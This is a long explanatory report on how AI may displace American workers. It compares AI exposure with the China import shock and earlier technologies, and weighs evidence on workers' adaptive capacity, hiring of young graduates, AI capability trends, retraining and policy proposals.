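The effect on an occupation also depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. In a model by the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues, demand for an occupation falls when a technology can do a little or a lot of everything its workers do, as happened to telephone operators with mechanical switching. If the technology takes over only one task, such as an economist's expense reports, workers spend the time on other tasks and demand may even rise. The researchers found that, at firms that had adopted AI, demand for high-wage occupations had grown slightly relative to others, although those occupations were the most exposed.

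### The case that AI is unlike the China shock

*AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, makes the most detailed argument that AI will be easier to absorb than Chinese imports were. Its economists calculated how much imports from China grew between 1991 and 2007 relative to each industry's output, then assigned that figure to everyone in the industry. About 82 per cent of workers were in industries with no measured increase, and 14 per cent were in industries where it was below 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 per cent, about 6 million people, all worked in manufacturing. In footwear, the increase was 77 points.

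Nobody knows how much of a job AI must be able to do before the worker is at risk, so the economists tried several cutoffs. Fewer than 1 per cent of American workers count as highly exposed if the cutoff is 90 per cent of their tasks, but 27 per cent do if it is half.

| | Workers most exposed to Chinese imports | AI: at least half of tasks | AI: at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
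| Workers with an advanced degree for every ten with no more than a high school diploma | About 1 | About 11 | About 30 |
| Share who are in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two thirds |

Part of the difference arises because Americans have more schooling than they did in the early 1990s, but a gap remains when the economists compare each group with the workforce of its own time. The workers most exposed to imports were 5.9 percentage points less likely than average to have a bachelor's degree, while the groups exposed to AI are 13 to 30 points more likely.

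Education and pay matter because better-paid workers coped better with competition from Chinese imports. Over sixteen years, low-paid workers in industries exposed to those imports lost earnings equal to 1.2 years of their starting pay, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Low-paid workers more often stayed with their employer until a mass layoff.

Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. For AI, the top ten have only about 1.2 times the average. Layoffs and closures end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year, and the economists think the country could have easily absorbed the job losses from Chinese imports if they had been spread evenly.

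Education may also have protected whole places. In the podcast *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that Raleigh and San Jose were among the areas most exposed to imports and did fine. He attributes this to their many graduates, some of whom start businesses that hire the workers and use the buildings left behind by a declining industry. If he is right, AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the import shock well.

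The ratio of 1.2 shows that AI exposure is even across areas, but part of that evenness comes from the way researchers measure it. Import exposure was zero for most workers, so a furniture town could be many times above average, whereas nearly every place has clerks, teachers and managers with some exposed tasks. If the average area scores 30 per cent and the highest 36, the ratio is 1.2. No area could then reach 5.8 times the average, because its score would be more than 100 per cent.

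### Who could cope with losing a job

Education and pay are only rough guides to how well someone would cope. Manning and Aguirre instead scored 356 occupations, which cover about 96 per cent of American workers, on four things:

- savings, measured as the typical worker's wealth outside homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit cards
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score
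- how densely packed jobs of all kinds are in the areas where the occupation's workers live
- skill transferability

They calculated how far each occupation was from the average on each of the four measures, weighted the measures equally and ranked the results. An occupation with an adaptive capacity of 22 is better placed to adapt than the occupations of 22 per cent of American workers.

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to be better placed to cope, with a correlation of 0.502 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, compared with about 18.5 million if the two measures were unrelated. But 6.1 million of the highly exposed workers are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical or administrative work.

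| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Software testers | 60% | 97 | 200,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

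In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a version of the study for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women. The group is spread across the country, making up between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of workers in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. San Jose has one of the lower shares, at 2.9 per cent.

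Savings account for much of the reassuring correlation. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Exposed occupations also have slightly more older workers. In past studies, savings helped people get through a job search but did little for their later pay. Highly exposed workers therefore have a clear advantage in getting through a period without work, but a weaker one in finding another job that uses their skills.

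In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a published comment on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) suggests weighting the four measures by how much each has helped displaced workers in the past. He would also test a version that includes housing, since a home is many families' main form of saving. He adds that younger workers may switch occupations more easily but have more to lose, because most of their lifetime earnings are still to come.

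His main objection is that an occupation can do well while the people already in it do badly. He and other economists linked the text of American patents to the earnings records of individual workers from 1980 to 2010. Where new technology replaced routine work, the earnings of existing workers fell, in both manual and cognitive jobs and for people with and without college degrees.

Other technologies raised demand for an occupation, mostly increasing the number of people employed in it. Newcomers to these occupations earned more, but existing workers still lost a little on average. The losses were largest among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. Papanikolaou thinks the higher earners' pay probably reflected skills that were hard to use elsewhere. Much of the damage came when they lost their jobs, often involuntarily.

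This evidence complicates the Economic Innovation Group's argument. Well-paid factory workers did recover from import competition, but high pay within an occupation did not protect workers when technology changed the occupation. A senior analyst might earn twice as much as a new one because of experience that AI makes less valuable. The firm could then hire more analysts and still have less use for the senior one.

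### Rival predictions

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds the comparison with Chinese imports encouraging. In a May 2026 post, he argues that AI is following "the same playbook" (Apollo, 2026). Chinese imports hurt manufacturing, but growth in services, exports and new businesses kept national unemployment low. Slok expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and notes that half of the job growth since 1980 came in occupations that did not exist that year. He has also argued that cheaper professional work will attract more customers (Rogelberg, 2026). His example is radiology, where AI has automated part of the work while the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in a decade.

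National unemployment was low for much of the time the furniture towns were losing their factories, so a low rate is weak reassurance for the people a shock hits. Slok's second argument requires sales to rise by more than the labour needed per unit falls, as in Bessen's formula. Radiology may meet that condition, but an ageing population would need more scans even without AI. Nobody has estimated how strongly demand responds to price for most exposed kinds of work, so it is unclear how far the radiology example applies to work such as insurance claims.

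Most of the jobs that replaced factory work were in services, and some of those are now exposed to AI. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, projects that AI could eliminate 16 per cent of jobs in finance and in professional services within two to five years, compared with 3.6 per cent in health care and 0.6 per cent in hotels and restaurants. A displaced financial analyst could probably still find work, but much of the available work would pay far less.

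Autor, by contrast, says that AI will displace workers but will not repeat the China shock. He gives three differences in Gardels's *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*. Chinese imports hit particular regions, while AI will affect job functions all over the country. Imports wiped out whole industries, while AI will mostly change tasks and occupations within industries. Most American firms experienced imports only as competition, but many will welcome AI because it lets them produce the same with less.

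The first of these differences helps places more than it helps workers. Autor points out that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a "clerical shock", because there was "no clerical capital of America" to collapse. Towns are better off when losses are thinly spread, since their shops and schools keep most of their customers and taxpayers. But spreading the losses can also hide them. Britain's hand spinners were spread across the country too, and few people noticed what happened to them. The 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider poorly placed to adapt resemble the spinners, because most are women and they live throughout the country.

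The third difference depends on who owns the technology, as it did with the power loom. An insurance company that adopts AI keeps the savings and may use some of them to expand, but a self-employed translator whose clients switch to AI gains nothing from their savings.

Autor worries mainly about lower pay. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, he says that people who lose their work to automation can usually find another job, but rarely one that pays as well, because their expertise has lost its value. He adds that the new jobs usually go to other people, so some workers could lose most of what they had even if the average worker gained 5 per cent.

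A third group expects whole cities to suffer. Frey (2025), in *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, warns that cities may underestimate AI, as manufacturing towns underestimated the technology that threatened them. Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, imagines a jobless finance professional from Philadelphia's suburbs taking the place in American politics that the laid-off Youngstown factory worker has held for two decades.

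Many of these warnings rely on figures from Digital Planet. Its median projection is that 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs are at risk, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The share of jobs at risk is highest in San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle, and several university towns, including Boulder and Ann Arbor, also rank high. Manning and Aguirre single out some college towns too, but because of their office clerks, while Digital Planet's list also reflects programmers, writers and analysts.

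Losing a high-paid job could hurt local businesses more than losing a low-paid one. The mill-town example assumes that workers spend half their pay locally and that each local job needs $80,000 of sales. On those assumptions, four mill workers earning $40,000 each support one local job, and so does one software developer earning $160,000. High earners save a larger share of their pay, so the real difference is smaller.

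Even so, few places in these projections lose jobs on the scale that Youngstown did. Digital Planet counted only gross losses, leaving out any jobs that AI might create. It projects that the District of Columbia, the most vulnerable place at state level, would lose 11.3 per cent of its jobs, less than twice the national figure of about 6 per cent. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the project, told Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, that 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas. But AI can do little of the work in those manufacturing areas, so almost any office city would look highly exposed by comparison.

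Chakravorti also expects displaced professionals to be more effective politically than factory workers were, because they write well and know how to reach their representatives. If he is right, they would have an advantage that the handloom weavers lacked, but it might do little for clerks in Laramie, whose interests could be different.

### Whether the reassuring case would hold in a large shock

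Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether language models of the GPT-4 generation could halve the time they take. The Economic Innovation Group describes the tasks that passed as ones that AI can do, which is a stronger claim. Suppose four clerks each spend half their hours on exposed tasks. Their exposure score is 50 per cent whether AI speeds up those tasks or does them by itself. If AI halves the time the tasks take, it frees a quarter of the clerks' hours, so three clerks can do the work of four. If AI does the tasks by itself, two clerks can do it.

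AI systems can now carry out long series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one, which moves many tasks towards the second case. Better models also bring more tasks over the threshold, so the 27 per cent figure is probably now too low. Updated ratings might change how many jobs are at risk more than who is exposed, since the exposed work would still mostly be done at a computer by fairly well-educated people.

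The evidence on graduates' resilience comes from shocks in which other graduate jobs were growing. When a shoe factory closed in 2003, its accountant could apply to a hospital or a software company, because imports had hurt the shoe industry and not accountancy. AI can affect accountants at all three employers at once. Autor is right that towns cope better when losses are spread across industries, but such losses remove an individual worker's easiest option, which is to do the same job elsewhere.

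Web designers, for example, have the highest possible rank for adaptive capacity, and many of their skills would suit jobs in programming. But Digital Planet projects that AI could eliminate 55 per cent of jobs in both occupations. That may well be too high, but if both occupations shrink together, the designers' skills will help them much less than their rank implies.

Manning and Aguirre's formula for skill transferability cannot register a shock of this kind:

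transferability = sum over occupations of (jobs × projected growth factor × similarity) ÷ sum over occupations of (jobs × projected growth factor)

The growth factor is 1 plus the growth that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for an occupation between 2024 and 2034, so an occupation projected to grow by 10 per cent has a factor of 1.1. The formula gives the average similarity, in skills and activities, between a worker's occupation and all the jobs in the economy. If every occupation lost half its jobs, the factor of one half would cancel out of the numerator and denominator, and every worker's transferability would stay the same. But there would be half as many jobs to move to and far more people competing for them.

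Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that if large numbers of clerks moved into child care, they could make things harder for everyone in that occupation, even though AI can do little of the work. In the Brookings version, Manning and colleagues say that their index is most informative when a worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable. The index is a good guide to which workers would need the most help after scattered layoffs, but a much weaker guide to how graduates would cope if many kinds of office work shrank together.

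The Economic Innovation Group's own figures show a similar weakness in the geographical argument. At the broadest cutoff, the share of workers exposed to AI is 5.7 times the share highly exposed to Chinese imports. The ten areas that imports hit hardest had 5.8 times the average exposure to them. So if exposed workers lost their jobs at the same rate as in the China shock, an average American area would lose about as large a share of its jobs to AI as those ten areas lost to Chinese imports.

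Estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports range from 1 million to 2 million, when 6 million workers were highly exposed. At the same ratio of lost jobs to highly exposed workers, AI would eliminate 4.5 to 9 per cent of all jobs, a range that includes Digital Planet's median projection. This is a rough calculation, because some of the jobs lost to imports were outside the exposed industries and nobody knows whether AI will displace workers at a similar rate. At the narrowest cutoff, the share of jobs lost in the average area would be less than a fifth of the share lost to Chinese imports.

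People would have trouble escaping a shock that large by moving. When Chinese imports hit regions with many graduates, many people moved away, but a move from Boston to Seattle would not help much if most cities were cutting the same office jobs. Ozimek's remedy for weak places, attracting more educated people, would also work less well if AI had reduced demand for their work.

The Economic Innovation Group considers such a shock unlikely, partly because firms would need time to build the computing hardware to replace millions of workers. It also argues that a national shock would be easier to fight than a local one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do little for a handful of furniture towns. If every region lost jobs, it could cut rates to encourage spending and hiring everywhere.

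Lower interest rates could replace much of the lost spending, which would protect restaurants, builders and other local employers. Lower rates could not restore the value of a skill that AI supplies more cheaply, so they would help a waiter in San Jose more than a software tester. The Economic Innovation Group also expects a large AI shock to bring rapid economic growth, which could create work and pay for help. But it accepts that an overnight shock of this size would be unprecedented, which would make comparisons with the China shock pointless.

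## How fast AI is spreading, and whether new work and public help can keep pace

How suddenly AI could affect the job market depends on how fast it improves and how fast employers adopt it. Both happened slowly with the power loom, which took about two decades after its first commercial use to double in speed and didn't spread widely until the 1820s.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling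 time of about 6.5 months over the whole record and 4.3 months since 2023, so progress has sped up.

The table compares average doubling times.

| Shock | What grew | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Power loom, 1803–22 | Speed of the loom | About 19 years |
| Power loom, 1813–33 | Number in use in Britain | About 4 years |
| Chinese imports, 1991–2007 | Share of the manufactured goods Americans bought | 4 to 5 years |
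| Dial telephones, 1930–40 | Share of the Bell system | About 11 years |
| AI, 2026 | Length of software task a model completes half the time | 3.6 months |

The loom's speed and the length of the tasks AI can handle measure what a machine can do, while the other rows show how far a product had spread. The two can differ widely, and a model that can handle a task twice as long does not replace twice as many people.

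### Why use lags behind ability

The need to check AI's work is one reason for the lag. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and AI gets it right half the time. If checking the result takes two hours, using AI takes seven hours on average, including five to redo failed work, which saves three hours. If checking takes six hours, using AI takes eleven hours on average, longer than doing the task without it.

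Software is easier to check than judgement, because programmers can run tests on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly by rewarding right answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

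Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

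The Bell system took almost sixty years to convert all its telephone exchanges to dialling, but language models need no new exchange or mill on the user's premises, since they run over the internet on computers that offices already have. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 per cent of the American adults surveyed used language models at work by the middle of 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The survey counts someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email as a user, so it is a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over.

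An organisation that adopts AI slowly protects its workers only while it keeps its customers, and the handloom weavers lost theirs. A new company that relies on AI from the start can take customers from an old one, and a client can stop using a translator in an afternoon. Hospitals and tax offices face little competition of this kind, so AI will probably change their work more slowly than it changes customer service or freelance writing.

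### What payroll records show

The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of ADP, the country's largest payroll software company. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses these records to track millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

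The 19 per cent gap is relative to less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. If an exposed occupation started with 100 young workers, and less exposed jobs for young people grew by 10 per cent, the occupation would now employ 89 young workers, rather than the 110 it would have if it had kept pace.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and dismissals played a smaller part. Young workers change jobs often, so their numbers fall quickly when hiring slows. If a firm has 100 juniors and 30 per cent leave each year, it has to hire 30 a year to keep 100. If it hires only 20 a year, it has 83 juniors after two years without dismissing anyone.

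The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks in a worker's place. Where they mostly use it to help the worker, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers a way to think about this split. It separates two effects of AI on a firm. Higher productivity raises demand for all workers, while AI also changes the tasks that each type of worker does. Suppose AI lets a firm grow until it needs 8 per cent more workers of every type, but also takes over a fifth of junior workers' work and none of senior workers'. Demand for senior workers then rises by 8 per cent, and demand for junior workers falls by about 14 per cent.

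Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for higher interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it began before generative AI. It is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

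### People whom nobody hired

A second American estimate covers office work in general. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit for retraining workers. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

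Extending an old trend is a weaker method than comparing two groups, because the gap between the trend and the actual figures reflects everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Their figures on job advertisements are more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

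Even if AI caused the whole fall since April 2023, the loss of 700,000 from about 32.6 million is roughly 0.6 per cent a year, well below the 2.5 per cent that retirement can absorb. Forecast losses are much faster. Digital Planet's projection for finance and professional services implies losses of 3 to 8 per cent a year, close to the rates in the historical transitions that failed.

### The milder findings

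Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to look for harm from AI where they thought it would appear first, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

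Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but had not recently looked for one, which added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. They could still have missed a modest rise, because a household survey reaches relatively few people in such a narrow group.

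Studies from abroad have also found mild effects. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI contributed to the decline.

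Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. But workers often do not know why an employer let them go, and the survey could not count jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

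Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The payroll study counts jobs in exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now manages a shop appears in neither count, so employment in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising. Something similar happened to young American women who came of age after their town's telephone exchange switched to dialling. They became typists and waitresses instead of operators.

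Timing may explain some of it too. Fairlie and Wu point out that firms often cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so low unemployment in 2026 could reflect either a small shock or the start of a large one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within about five years, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he had thought it would.

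### Whether the way round is closing for the young

In the technology shocks that did the least damage, young people adjusted by not entering the shrinking trade. A fall in entry-level hiring could therefore be partly good news, because it spares mid-career workers.

AI differs from those cases in its effect on young workers. Farms that shed labour did not need a new generation of farmhands later, but firms that stop hiring junior accountants will presumably still want senior ones. Juniors learn by doing simple work, such as first drafts and routine checks, that AI now does cheaply. Each firm can save money by not training juniors and hope to recruit experienced people from its rivals, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit.

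A shortage of senior workers would appear slowly. A profession of 100,000 seniors who each work for 35 years needs about 2,900 new ones a year. If 19 per cent fewer people become seniors, the profession falls short by about 540 a year, which adds up to about 5 per cent of its seniors after ten years. If AI has by then made seniors 5 per cent more productive, and demand for their services has not grown, there would be no noticeable shortage, but the young people who never got in would still have lost a career.

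The second difference is where the other jobs are. Much of the graduate work that young people trained for after 1980 is now exposed to AI. In *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect growth in health care, construction and management, and estimate that about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential. A twenty-year-old can still choose nursing, but a twenty-four-year-old with a computer science degree has to start again, and may have debts from the first degree. According to Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as that of a major recession.

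AI could also lower the expertise needed to enter an occupation, as ride-hailing apps did for taxi driving, and let people move between office jobs that used to require separate training. The subtitle of a Burning Glass Institute report describes AI as both making office careers harder to enter and opening new routes between jobs. Present evidence suggests that young people have fewer alternative routes into work than before, but most are still finding jobs.

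### If AI takes the new tasks too

In earlier shocks, new tasks eventually gave people work because machines could not do them. AI may be different, because a system that can learn most kinds of office work could also learn the new kinds it creates, perhaps before many people have trained for them. If so, when customers save money on insurance and spend it on legal advice, AI would do the added legal work.

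How long a new task stays with people matters as much as how many new tasks there are. In a steady state,

share of workers in new tasks = share of work created each year × years before machines can do it

If new tasks amounting to 0.5 per cent of all work appear each year, and people do each one for 40 years before machines take it over, these tasks eventually employ 20 per cent of workers. If machines take over each task after five years, the share is 2.5 per cent. Doubling the rate at which new tasks appear would then raise it only to 5 per cent.

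Some of the jobs in Dixon's survey look vulnerable in this way. SmarterArticles gives AI data labeller and AI compliance specialist as examples. Labellers prepare the data models learn from, and better models may need less of it. A compliance specialist may last longer, because regulators want a person to be responsible. New human work seems most likely to survive where results are hard to check, where the law or the customer insists on a person, or where the job needs hands. The first kind of work depends on a weakness in today's models that developers are working to remove.

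Economists' standard reply is that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 20 reports or 5 care plans, and a person can produce 2 of either in an hour. Each care plan the machine makes means 4 fewer reports, while each one a person makes means only 1 fewer, so a firm that is short of computing time will give the care plans to people. If reports sell for $5 each, a machine-made care plan costs the firm $20 in lost sales, so a person making two an hour could be worth up to $40 an hour.

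The reply depends on computing being scarce. If computing becomes so plentiful that an hour of it costs $2, the machine makes a care plan for 40 cents, and the person's work is worth at most 80 cents an hour. The argument shows why there may always be work for people, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. The handloom weavers of the 1830s, for example, were fully employed but did not earn a living wage.

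Models of the labour market give different results depending on how easily people change jobs and how cheap AI is. In *Labor, Despite AI*, one of the hopeful ones, workers retrain and unemployment stays low. The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) is less hopeful. AI systems apply for the same vacancies as people and cost 70 per cent of a human wage. Firms grow from 250 positions to 312, and about 94 per cent of the people they dismiss find work again at some point. Yet AI ends up with just over a third of the jobs, and unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than in the same market without AI. It is about 9 points higher shortly after AI arrives, then falls and partly rises again.

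In a version of the simulation where firms cannot dismiss anyone, people still hold 5 fewer jobs because AI fills openings they would have filled. When dismissals are allowed, they hold 12 fewer. This resembles the American payroll data, in which hiring fell and dismissals did not rise much.

The data so far fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic models. Their predictions would diverge if AI became much cheaper than people at most of the work that displaced workers could move into. In 2026 AI is still weak at much physical work and some kinds of judgement, so the historical pattern, in which displaced people found other, often worse-paid work, remains the better guide for the next few years. That pattern would tell us little about an economy in which AI learns new office tasks faster than people do.

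### Whether retraining can keep up

Even if enough new work appears, people need time to move into it. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) presents a numerical model of how the speed of AI adoption interacts with a limited capacity to adjust. A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose a country can move a million extra people a year into new occupations, and nine million people need to move because of AI. If they are displaced evenly over nine years, nobody waits. If the same number are displaced evenly over three years, six million are waiting at the end of the third year, and the queue takes another six years to clear. The average wait is then three years.

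Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (between 6 million and 16 million) may need new jobs over the next decade. That is about 1.1 million a year, which is small compared with ordinary layoffs and closures. But most of the 11 million would have to change occupation. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and almost half have no established route into a growing job. Retraining everyone who needs it would take a programme nearly twenty times as large as the training under Trade Adjustment Assistance during the import surge.

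Researchers also disagree about how well training works. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law, rarely raised people's skills. Many participants went back to their old field. Most of the successes were pay gains, some of which might have happened without training, because people tend to enrol when their earnings are unusually low. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, did best.

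A natural recovery in pay is less likely to explain the gains that Hyman and colleagues found among AI-exposed workers, because many people in their comparison group had presumably seen their pay dip too. But most of those gains came from moving to less exposed work, and many participants in the other study did not move. Training seems to help people who change field, but public programmes are not good at getting people to do so.

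Another advantage of apprenticeships is that an employer has agreed to hire someone at the entry level. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) describes Rachel Lipson's call for early-career support that would be worth having even if the AI shock turns out to be small. The article also mentions degree apprenticeships that raised the pay of early childhood educators. The example is modest, but it involves work that AI can do little of.

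### What is law and what is only proposed

In the United States, almost all the help available to workers who lose jobs to AI comes from programs older than the technology, mainly unemployment insurance and courses under the federal training law. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has lapsed, was for workers who lost jobs to imports, not software.

There are many proposals for public help. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, has a five-part plan, and members of Congress have introduced bills to revive trade assistance and raise unemployment benefits. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

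Of these ideas, Sperling's best fits the historical evidence, because the clearest difference between the transitions that went well and those that failed was whether workers had decent jobs to go to. But funding new jobs would not ensure that displaced workers get or take them. In Britain's coalfields, many of the new warehouse jobs went to newcomers, and a displaced financial analyst might choose a long job search over a care worker's pay. The plan would probably help clerks more than analysts, and clerks are less able to cope with losing a job.

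Governments can also try to slow the spread of AI. Past transitions tended to go better when the technology spread more slowly. In October 2026 China issued guidelines on how quickly labour-intensive industries should deploy AI. Their effect will depend on how officials enforce them.

Delay can do harm, as Ricardo warned and as the later record of the districts that rioted against threshing machines suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they object to protecting existing jobs and institutions as an end in itself. The extra time is worthwhile if a government uses it to train people and create job openings. Limiting deployment does not by itself oblige firms to hire beginners, who are the ones losing out in the American data so far.
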